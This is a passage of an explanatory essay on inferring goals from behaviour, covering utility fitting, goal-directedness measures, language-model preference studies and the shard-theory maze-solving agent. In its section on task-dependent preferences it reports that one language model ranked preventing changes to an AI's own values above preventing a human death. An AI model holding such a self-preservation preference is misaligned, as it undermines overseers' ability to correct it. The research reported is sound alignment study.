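Economists have studied blended models too. An agent that adds up its selves' utilities with fixed weights has a single ranking, which cannot explain the diner. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, a working paper, therefore considers models in which the menu affects how the selves' utilities combine. The published version, *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015), assumes that the researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine. Even then, the model typically has no testable implications unless something limits the number of selves.

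The working paper measures how far an agent's behaviour departs from a single ranking and counts the departures as "mistakes". If we also assume that the rule for combining utilities does not depend on their scale, a model generally needs at most five selves per mistake. A model with a dozen selves can then typically fit any two mistakes, wherever they occur, so the diner's order is little evidence against it. If independent evidence fixes the number of selves, researchers can look for behaviour with more mistakes than that number can accommodate. Ambrus and Rozen concluded that researchers need reliable information about how many selves there are.

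For an agent in a maze, limiting the model to a few units is not enough of a restriction. Suppose there are four units, each favouring a different direction and ignoring the future. If the agent goes up 70% of the time in some square and in each other direction 10% of the time, the context-weighted model reproduces this with a weight of ln 7 ≈ 1.95 on the up unit and 0 on the others. Other weights reproduce the policy in every other square, as long as no move has a probability of exactly zero. The agent could then be described as having four shards, but these would explain nothing because the weights would contain the entire policy.

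### Rational and anti-rational planners

People, and probably trained agents, often choose badly by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann represent this with a *planner* p, a function that maps a reward function R to a policy π = p(R). The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and limitations, and an observer sees only the policy.

A baby that likes juice and picks what it likes best will take the juice. A baby that hates juice and picks what it likes least will also take the juice. In general, every planner p has an opposite, −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its negative:

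(−p)(R) = p(−R), so (−p)(−R) = p(R)

A rational planner that maximises reward R and an anti-rational planner that minimises −R produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour cannot distinguish the two planners. Any reward function is compatible with any policy if there is no restriction on the planner, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

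The anti-rational explanation is barely more complicated than the rational one, though it may seem absurdly so. Armstrong and Mindermann compared the two using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Adding two minus signs turns a program that produces p and R into one that produces −p and −R, so in any reasonable programming language the lengths differ by only a few bits.

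Several useless explanations are also about as short as any explanation can be. One pairs the planner that ignores its input with a reward of zero. Another pairs R_π with a greedy planner, which takes whichever action gives the highest immediate reward. A program can build either one by running the correct explanation to obtain the policy and then adding a short wrapper, so the correct explanation cannot be much shorter than the useless ones. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

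Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the useless ones. It would have to specify the exact size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour might work by computing what the person wants and how they plan. The reasonable explanation would then be about as short as any, but the version with both signs reversed would still be only a few bits longer than that.

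Critics answered that similar reasoning applies to physics, where the laws and the initial conditions also have to be inferred together. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but this does not matter for making predictions because either theory will do. The difference does matter for preferences if someone intends to act on them, because an assistant that attributes R to the baby will fetch juice, while one that attributes −R will hide it.

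The context-weighted model has the same ambiguity for each unit separately. Since gᵢQᵢ = (−gᵢ)(−Qᵢ), a juice-loving unit with a weight of 2 has the same effect as a juice-hating unit with a weight of −2. With three units, eight combinations of signs give the same policy. Requiring every weight to be zero or positive leaves only one of them, but this is an assumption about rationality, namely that a more active unit makes the agent more likely to do what the unit favours.

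### Added assumptions and richer data

Armstrong and Mindermann left open the possibility of inferring preferences. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond favouring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that people are more likely to choose better options but make random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann thought it promising to start from this assumption and then let a program adjust its model of the planner to fit systematic mistakes.

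The conclusions depend on the assumption. Two assumptions about how the doughnut walker plans led to opposite conclusions from the same routes. For trained agents, a researcher can at least state the assumption and check how much the inferred units change under a different one.

Observing the agent in new environments can separate two reward functions if the planner is known, as with the glass in front of the cheese, but it cannot separate R with p from −R with −p. It also leaves open what the agent believes. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that loses only if Bob has a particular pair of tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the favourable odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens.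 Her call is consistent with both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this hand.

One could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting the result would again depend on assumptions about how people behave. One could also read the algorithm she follows. If it estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are good, she wants money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are poor, she wants Bob to win. Armstrong and Mindermann warned that this method works only if the variables in the algorithm mean what their names suggest. The same problem affects evidence from inside networks.

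Predictions about an agent can be useful even when its beliefs are uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes the set of actions an AI might take in a changed environment, allowing for every model of the world consistent with its past behaviour. This set is informative if it is small.

### Restrictions that make the model testable

The constructions above succeed because parts of the model are free to vary, and a researcher can restrict each of those parts. One restriction is to fix the number of units well below the number that could explain any behaviour. Another is to list the allowed contexts, such as "cheese within five squares", before looking at the behaviour. A list like this rules out the four direction units, whose contexts were the individual squares of the maze.

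The third restriction is that the weights must also hold in situations that the researcher did not use to estimate them. In the example of the baby with a juice unit and a toy unit, juice still scores 3 for the juice unit and 0 for the toy unit, the toy box scores 0 and 3, and the high chair scores 2 for both. Suppose that in one room the baby chooses juice over the toy box 73% of the time and over the high chair 50% of the time. Under the softmax rule, these two results fix the weights at 2/3 for the juice unit and 1/3 for the toy unit.

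Suppose we add a picnic rug that scores 1 for juice and 3 for toys. Its total is 2/3 + 1, or about 1.67, compared with 2 for the juice, so the baby should choose the juice over the rug about 58% of the time. If it chooses the rug 80% of the time, the model is wrong, and the researcher may not change the weights to fit the result because the context is the same. A model with more weights needs more data before it can be tested. Two units in five contexts have ten weights, which can in general fit ten measurements perfectly, so testing the model takes at least eleven.

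The last restriction is that the model must be shorter than a table of the behaviour, as Baker's compression condition requires. Suppose a researcher records an agent's moves in 120 different situations in a maze. With four possible moves, each move takes 2 bits, so the table takes 240 bits. Before looking at the moves, the researcher lists 16 places that a unit might seek, 8 features that might serve as contexts and 8 possible thresholds for each feature.

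A model with one unit, which always heads for the top right corner, takes 4 bits to specify, because 2⁴ = 16. Suppose it predicts 36 of the 120 moves wrongly. The description has to include these errors to reproduce the behaviour. It takes about 7 bits to give the number of errors, 102 to say which moves they are, and 57 to say which of the three other moves the agent made each time.

A second model adds a cheese unit that takes over when the cheese is close. This takes 4 more bits for the place, 3 for the feature and 3 for the threshold. Suppose this model gets only 12 moves wrong.

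| Description | Units and contexts | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of moves | none | none | 240 bits |
| Corner unit | 4 bits | 166 bits | 170 bits |
| Corner and cheese units | 14 bits | 79 bits | 93 bits |

These totals leave out the bit or two needed to state the number of units. The second model is by far the shortest, and a description this short would be very unlikely to arise by chance. At most 2⁹³ of the 2²⁴⁰ possible lists of moves have descriptions of 93 bits or fewer, so an agent moving at random would produce such a list less than once in 10⁴³ attempts.

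The same calculation limits what a theorist can add later. A third unit with its own context would add 10 bits to the description, and each error it removed would subtract about 5, so it would have to remove at least three of the 12 errors to shorten the description overall. Relabelling the errors as 12 new contexts would not shorten it, because the description would still have to identify those situations and specify what the agent does in each.

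*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises the problem of how finely to specify a goal, and description length also gives a practical answer to this. A mouse might want any cheese, this particular cheese, or cheese only if it can eat it now. Each extra condition adds bits to the description, so it is worth including only if it removes enough errors. A researcher can use this test to choose a description on the evidence so far. Rajcic and Søgaard would deny that it reveals the goal the mouse objectively has, since they hold that measures of goal-directedness only show how well a formal model fits a system.

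The test's result depends on the researcher's lists. If cheese were one of 65,536 candidate places instead of 16, naming it would take 16 bits instead of 4. Someone who wrote the lists after seeing the moves could include an entry for the agent's whole policy and then describe that policy in a few bits. Beating a plain list of moves is also a low standard. If the rule "keep a hand on the right-hand wall" described the same moves in 60 bits, it would be a better description than the one using the two units.

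Even a model that meets all four restrictions does not determine which units the agent has. Suppose that the baby's two units share a discount and predict the joint policy, with weights of 3 for juice and 1 for toys. Writing J and T for their scores, the total for any action is

3J + T = 2(J + T) + (J − T)

The right-hand side describes a different pair of units, one that likes juice and toys equally and one that likes juice and dislikes toys. As long as the weights change to match, this pair produces the same behaviour as the original pair in every situation, including ones nobody has observed.

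Shard theorists claim that units are dormant most of the time, which gives them one reason to prefer the first pair. In a context where the baby cares only about juice, the first description needs one active unit and the second needs two. This reason doesn't apply where both interests are always active. The two descriptions then differ only in what would happen if someone disabled a unit inside the network. Without the juice unit, the first baby would seek only toys, whereas the second baby, without the unit that likes both, would seek juice and avoid toys.

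## Scoring a goal by how well it predicts behaviour

When many utility functions fit the same behaviour, an observer can still judge each one by how much it helps to predict that behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of the mind on this idea. People take the *intentional stance* towards a system when they predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, they may ascribe a goal to the system whenever doing so helps them predict what it does.

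*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near the chosen temperature" and "switch on the heating when the room is cold" are about equally simple descriptions. The stance is more useful for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, whose policy network plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

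*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes Dennett to mean that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, and that the only question is how well that description models it. But Dennett did think that some objective patterns can be described only from the intentional stance. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) recounts his thought experiment about Martians who predict human behaviour by calculating the physics in full detail. He argued that they would still miss these patterns. So a claim about a goal is false if it predicts badly, much as formalists hold for claims about utility.

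### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation, which Langosco and colleagues later used to define goal misgeneralisation. In their example, an object moves around a grid with four coloured balloons, and the calculation compares two descriptions of it. An "agent" heads for a balloon but sometimes makes mistakes, while a "device" chooses each move from its previous move and whatever is directly in front of it. The two descriptions start out equally probable, and Bayes' rule updates their probabilities using the object's path. An object that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device. Another took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it was still classified as an agent because its path was even less probable for a device.

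In one run, the object headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching the first. The researchers scored each description of the object by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so lower scores are better. Describing the object as an agent with one fixed goal scored 92.1, as a device 64.5, and as an agent that could switch goals 30.3. An observer who considered only fixed goals would have chosen the device description and concluded that the object had no goal, although two goals in succession explain its path best.

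Without a penalty for switching goals, a new goal at every step could explain any path. This method adds a penalty for each switch, about 4.4 points at step 20, which is small compared with the 62 points that switching saved here.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduced a continuous score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), to replace the classification of a system as either an agent or a device. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that the agent pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random.

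The observer first needs to know what behaviour U predicts. Assuming optimal behaviour would be too strict, since an agent can pursue cheese clumsily. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that some policy could attain. For each level, they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random policy that does exactly that well. This assumes nothing about the agent except how successful it is. For a single choice, these policies have the softmax form

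m_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | s, a])

Each value of β, the rationality parameter, corresponds to a level of success. At β = 0 the policy is random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action. When β is negative, it favours the worst actions. In tasks with several steps, a score that accounts for the randomness of the agent's later actions replaces E[U | s, a].

The observer then picks the β that best predicts what the agent does:

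MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[Σₜ (log m_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/k))]

k is the number of available actions, so the last term is the log-probability of a random guess. The average is over the agent's actual behaviour.

In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and steps towards it with probability 0.8. Cheese is worth 1 and its absence −1, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The most random policy with that expected utility also approaches with probability 0.8, and β = ln 2 produces it. Under this policy, the average log-probability of the mouse's moves is

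0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always approaches, an infinite β predicts every move with certainty, and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence. If a mouse approaches the cheese in eight trials out of ten, the policy that approaches it with probability 0.8 is about seven times as likely as random movement to produce those moves. If the mouse approaches the cheese in all ten trials, a policy that always approaches it is about 1,000 times as likely as random movement to produce those moves.

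### What the score guarantees

Rescaling the utility function, or adding a constant to it, does not change the score. If every utility doubles, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. With a simpler method that fixed β at 1, the score would depend on the scale of the utilities. The perfect mouse's average log-probability would be −0.13 with utilities of 1 and −1, but −0.018 with utilities of 2 and −2, even though its behaviour is the same in both cases.

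The score is never negative, and a random policy scores 0. The maximum is the sum of log k over all the agent's decisions, where k is the number of available actions, so longer tasks allow higher scores. A policy reaches the maximum if it always takes a uniquely best action. It also reaches the maximum if it always takes the uniquely worst action, so a mouse that always flees from cheese scores 0.69 for the utility function that rewards cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such policies a negative score if this seems wrong. A negative score would still not distinguish a mouse that hates cheese from an anti-rational one that likes it.

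An agent also scores 0 for anything it cannot affect, so a mouse cannot be goal-directed towards the weather.

When the utility function is unknown, the observer chooses a class of candidates and takes the highest score in the class. If the candidates depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three: the mouse prefers getting it, prefers not getting it, or is indifferent. For larger problems, the researchers represent the utility function as a neural network and optimise it together with β by gradient ascent. The search may miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

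### Tests on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square above where its move would have taken it. The reward is 10 for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for every other square.

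In the first experiment, the researchers raised the share of random actions in the agent's policy from 10% to 90%. The policy's score fell towards 0, both for the true reward function and for the best utility function that a small neural network could represent.

In the second, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and calculated an optimal policy for each size. The score for the true reward function fell as the goal grew, because more policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. An optimal agent goes to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares also predicts its path well. The researchers had computed these policies from the broad reward function, yet a narrower one scored higher, so the highest-scoring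 utility function need not be the one that produced the policy.

The score also depends on which variables the observer thinks to measure. Any policy fits some utility function over actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. If an agent pursues something the observer has not measured, the score may be misleadingly low. Rajcic and Søgaard object that tests of behaviour and tests of a network's internals both assume someone can list the possible goals in advance.

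### A mouse with two contexts

Suppose a mouse always approaches cheese when a lamp is on and always flees from it when the lamp is off, and the lamp is on in half the trials. A utility function that depends only on cheese has to predict the same chance of approaching in both conditions. The best prediction is 50%, so the score is 0. If the utility function can also depend on the lamp, it can give cheese a value of 1 in the light and −1 in the dark. With a high β, it then predicts every move, and the score is 0.69.

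| Mouse | Utility of cheese only | Utility of cheese and lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Always approaches | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Approaches at random 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Approaches only in the light, lamp on in 50% of trials | 0 | 0.69 |
| Approaches only in the light, lamp on in 80% of trials | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The second and fourth mice have the same score with the cheese-only function, because an observer who ignores the lamp cannot tell the mouse that wavers from the one that is completely predictable.

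Adding the lamp could not have lowered the third mouse's score, because MEG takes the highest score in a class of utility functions and the second class contains every function in the first. The score therefore does not establish that the mouse has two motivational units, one that seeks cheese and one that avoids it. With few observations, the score can rise even when there is no goal to detect. Suppose a mouse moves at random and an observer sees one trial in each of four rooms. A utility function with a separate value for cheese in each room fits all four moves, which gives an estimated score of 0.69 when the true score is 0.

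More trials would correct that mistake, but they would not show that the third mouse has two units. It could have a single desire for cheese in the light and safety in the dark, or it could be following an instruction. MacDermott and colleagues note that the goal-directedness of an agent that takes instructions is fully apparent only when the utility function can depend on the instruction. If someone has trained the mouse to fetch cheese when the lamp is on and to leave it alone otherwise, its only motivation may be to do what the lamp indicates.

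Comparing description lengths, as with the agent in the maze, can at least show whether the lamp matters. Orseau and colleagues add to the description length every time the goal switches, but a rule that ties the switches to the lamp adds to it only once.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted utility functions to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. They assumed that each outcome x has a utility that varies from one question to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

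P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fitted functions predicted choices more accurately for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

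Like MEG, this method assumes a utility function plus some randomness and checks how well they predict the model's choices. A model that answers "A" does not save anyone, so its MEG score with respect to actual lives would be 0. The fitted function describes a pattern in the model's answers, but fitting it does not test whether the same pattern guides anything else the model does.

The answers can also depend on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and pooled the results, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that some of the main findings did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. They also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the options or whether the model replied with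 a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

### Several motivations or none

A preference that reverses when the options swap places is hard to attribute to any motivation, but shard theory does predict preferences that change reliably with the situation. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of change by varying the task in which a choice arose. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

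In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture. In Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which the researchers ran all the checks, changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's output. Relative to its own average, every model favoured poorer regions more when writing a video script and richer ones more when it had no stated task.

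The second experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes. The overall rankings barely changed across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. Yet about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one task as in another. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's school essays, for six of seven world regions, preventing changes to an AI's own values or design ranked above preventing one death in that region. This was true of two regions in its video scripts and of none in the other tasks.

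As with the mouse and the lamp, a single utility function predicts these models' broad pattern of choices, and one that depends on the task predicts more. The regular shifts between tasks suggest that the models have some structured preferences, but they don't show that each task activates a different motivation. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it predicts a Reddit user would choose, so a single tendency to write convincingly for the occasion could produce all five rankings. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish changes in a model's preferences from changes in its predictions of what the user expects.

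Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested directly for several rankings. Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings at random, with equal probability:

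- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

The agent chooses A over B in 67% of cases and B over C in 67%, but A over C in only 33%. Each ranking is consistent on its own, but the mixture violates the condition.

Chawla and colleagues asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: the funniness of jokes, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Violations were more common than a single ranking with random noise would produce in nearly every case, and they remained when the researchers held the wording and option order fixed.

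This test assumes that the noise is the same for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let it vary. If A and B have steady utilities of 2 and 1, and C's utility averages 0 with a standard deviation of 3, the model will choose A over B almost always but A over C only about 75% of the time. This violates the condition even though the model has a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues also found full cycles, which unequal noise cannot explain. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

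They then fitted a model that allows up to five rankings and picks one at random for each choice. In most cases, it predicted choices between pairs of items left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains for moral dilemmas and half-lives. The effective number of rankings for moral dilemmas ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human respondents. The highest counts are doubtful, because the method recovered up to four rankings reliably from artificial data but did worse with five.

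The results on factual questions are the main reason not to equate rankings with motivations. Four of the seven models needed several rankings for city populations. Denver was 41st in DeepSeek-R1's main ranking but third in two others, which together accounted for 41% of its choices. The model presumably has no preference about Denver's size, so the rankings reflect inconsistent beliefs. Some of the moral rankings could also reflect inconsistent beliefs. Chawla and colleagues say they have not validated the rankings independently and make no claim about the mechanism behind them.

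Their rankings also have no triggers, since the fitted model picks a ranking at random. Combining the two designs would give a stricter test of context-dependent units. A researcher could estimate a few rankings from news articles and Reddit posts, then check whether the same rankings predict choices in school essays when only their weights are changed.

### From stated preferences to effort

A motivational unit should affect what an agent does as well as which outcome it says it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. The utility functions they fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. In one version the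 outcome was one the model had ranked high, and in the other, one it had ranked low. Judges who could not see the outcome compared the two entries.

| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

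The ranking that predicted nearly all of a model's stated choices had no detectable effect on its work, although the judges could detect better work and the models responded to other cues. The results for harmful outcomes show that a model's writing can depend on what its success would fund. One weakness is that three of the four sets of outcomes consisted entirely of lives saved, so even a low-ranked outcome was usually good.

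Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured effort towards a goal that the prompt supplies. Their score separates effort from ability:

GD = (R − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R is the agent's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_able is the result the agent could achieve by using its abilities fully. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after taking noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers estimate R_able from how accurately the model measures a block when measuring is its only task. If random towers average 15 cm, the model could build towers of 18 cm, and it actually builds towers of 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

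Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all available by spring 2025, and most fell short of 1 on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it. The order of the models was roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. But a model may score low because it pursues the goal weakly, or because it is also pursuing something else, such as the short answers that its developers may have trained it to give. Everitt and colleagues measured only the goal in the prompt, so their score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

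A decoy can show more directly that an agent is drawn to something other than its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS 20B had to navigate a grid to a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs.

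An agent that wanted only to reach the goal square, and understood the grid, would ignore the key. But the prompt had explained what keys and doors do, so the agent may have expected to need the key without being attracted to keys themselves. Arghal and colleagues argue that judging an agent's goals requires looking at its internal representations as well as its behaviour. By training small networks, called probes, on the agent's activations, they recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were. A similar probe for whether the agent expected a locked door could help distinguish a mistaken belief from an attraction to keys.

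## Testing for motivational units in a maze-solving network

Turner's team looked for shards directly in one trained agent, a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 versions of it in the same project as the CoinRun agents that ran past their coin. During training, version n saw cheese only in the n-by-n block of squares at the top right of each maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) mostly studies version 5. The team looked for a pattern in where the mouse goes when the cheese can be anywhere, then changed the network's activations to see whether the mouse would go somewhere else.

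The network has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying still. It has no memory of earlier steps. The mazes are between 3 and 25 squares wide and contain no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode, and by the end of training the mouse reached it nearly every time.

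When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse goes to it in some mazes and heads for the top-right corner in others. In certain mazes it reaches neither. During training, going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward, because the cheese could be in any open square of the 5-by-5 block. The network therefore learned an attraction to a place that did not earn reward by itself, which matters in the dispute over power-seeking.

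### Predictions made in advance

Members of the team wrote down predictions throughout the project. Before publishing any results, Turner invited other researchers to do the same in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023). One question asked them to divide 100% between three possibilities: the network plans for a single objective, it has several goals that different contexts activate, or it has something weirder than either. One respondent gave the single objective 80% and another gave it 10%. A third put 99% on "weirder" and said the probability of contextual goals depended on the definition.

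The team had expected at least two goals, cheese and the corner, which was broadly right but also misled them. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a blog post that preceded the paper, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) admitted that they had at first dismissed as exceptions the mazes where the mouse did something else. They came to think that the mouse's goals were richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right".

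Some questions were too vague for their answers to be tested. Turner's questionnaire asked how likely the team was to conclude that the policy contained at least two sub-policies, and one respondent replied that they could conclude what they wanted. Turner made a much more precise prediction before the project began. He proposed checking whether the straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse's choice after accounting for the number of steps to it, and he expected that it would.

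### What predicts the mouse's choice

Grietzer and Turner (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, analysed 10,000 runs in random mazes. In many mazes the cheese is on the way to the corner, so the mouse doesn't have to choose between them. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split and the cheese was outside the block where it had appeared in training. They call the point where the routes split the decision square. The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time.

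They tried 11 measurements of each maze and found three that predicted the outcome reliably:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to get the cheese when any of the three distances was larger. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these distances into a probability, correctly predicted the outcome of 82.4% of the runs that the researchers held back for testing. The policy chooses its moves partly at random, so some of the remaining errors are unavoidable. For example, if the network gives the first step towards the cheese a probability of 60%, no rule can reliably predict what the mouse will do.

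This result easily passes Baker's compression test. Recording the outcomes of all 5,239 runs takes about 4,500 bits using only the overall rate of 71.4%, and about 3,500 bits using a rule that is right 82.4% of the time. The rule consists of four numbers and a choice of three measurements out of 11, so describing it takes far fewer bits than the 1,000 it saves. But the saving comes from the distances, so any theory that makes the network's choice depend on them in the same way gives the same saving, including one with a single utility function.

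The regression also doesn't show which unit responds to which distance. In the context-weighted subagent model, suppose a cheese unit scores only the route to the cheese and a corner unit scores only the route to the corner. The log-odds of choosing the cheese are then

g_cheese(c) · Q_cheese − g_corner(c) · Q_corner

The mouse's choices show only the difference in strength between the cheese unit and the corner unit. If the mouse goes for the cheese more often when the cheese is near the corner, the cheese unit may have become stronger or the corner unit weaker. Turner's team said that the cheese unit, which they call the "cheese-shard", becomes more active, but the statistics fit either explanation.

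The measurements are also correlated with each other, which can make a regression misleading. The team's first analysis had a fourth factor, which seemed to show, contrary to their expectations, that the mouse preferred the cheese more when the decision square was far from the corner. After a reader warned them about the correlations, they ran regressions on many subsets of the measurements and concluded that the fourth factor's apparent effect was a statistical artefact. The other three factors usually kept the same sign.

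### Could one utility function explain it?

Suppose the mouse assigns a fixed value V to the cheese and W to the corner, and discounts both by a factor of γ per step. At a fork with the cheese d steps away and the corner e steps away, it compares Vγᵈ with Wγᵉ. If γ = 0.9 and reaching the cheese takes eight steps, the cheese is worth 0.43V, whether it is at the end of a straight corridor or two squares away behind a wall. If straight-line distance affects the choice when the number of steps is the same, this simple utility function is wrong.

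Shard theory gives a reason to expect such an effect. During training, the mouse usually had to choose between routes when the cheese was close in the picture. If a shard becomes active in situations that resemble those where reinforcement occurred, cheese that looks close should attract the mouse even when the route is long.

The evidence for this effect is weak. Removing the straight-line distance to the cheese lowered the regression's accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, removing it did not lower accuracy, although the team's other main results held up. The two distances to the cheese have a correlation of 0.89, so their effects are hard to separate. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on versions 3 to 15 of the network, with about 550 mazes each. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine versions, zero in three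 and positive in one. Turner later said he should not have made this effect a headline result.

The distance between the cheese and the corner has a much stronger effect. Removing this distance lowered the accuracy to 75.9%, and its coefficient was negative in all 13 versions. In one maze, the mouse makes a four-square detour to fetch cheese near the corner, but in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner. Comparing two fixed values would not explain this behavior.

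A slightly more complicated utility function might explain it, though, and Grietzer and Turner proposed one themselves. The mouse receives some value on every turn, more when it is closer to the corner, plus a fixed amount for reaching the cheese. It discounts the future and doesn't know that the episode ends when it gets the cheese. The mouse then gives up little value by fetching cheese near the corner, because it stays in a high-value area on the way. Cheese that takes fewer steps to reach is also more attractive, because the mouse discounts it less.

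This function accounts for both of the strong effects without any change in the mouse's goals. Grietzer and Turner doubted that it would predict the numbers well but said it deserved a fair test, which they did not carry out. The function does not obviously explain why straight-line distance to the cheese would matter, but that effect disappeared in the second batch. The statistics therefore rule out the simplest utility function but not this one.

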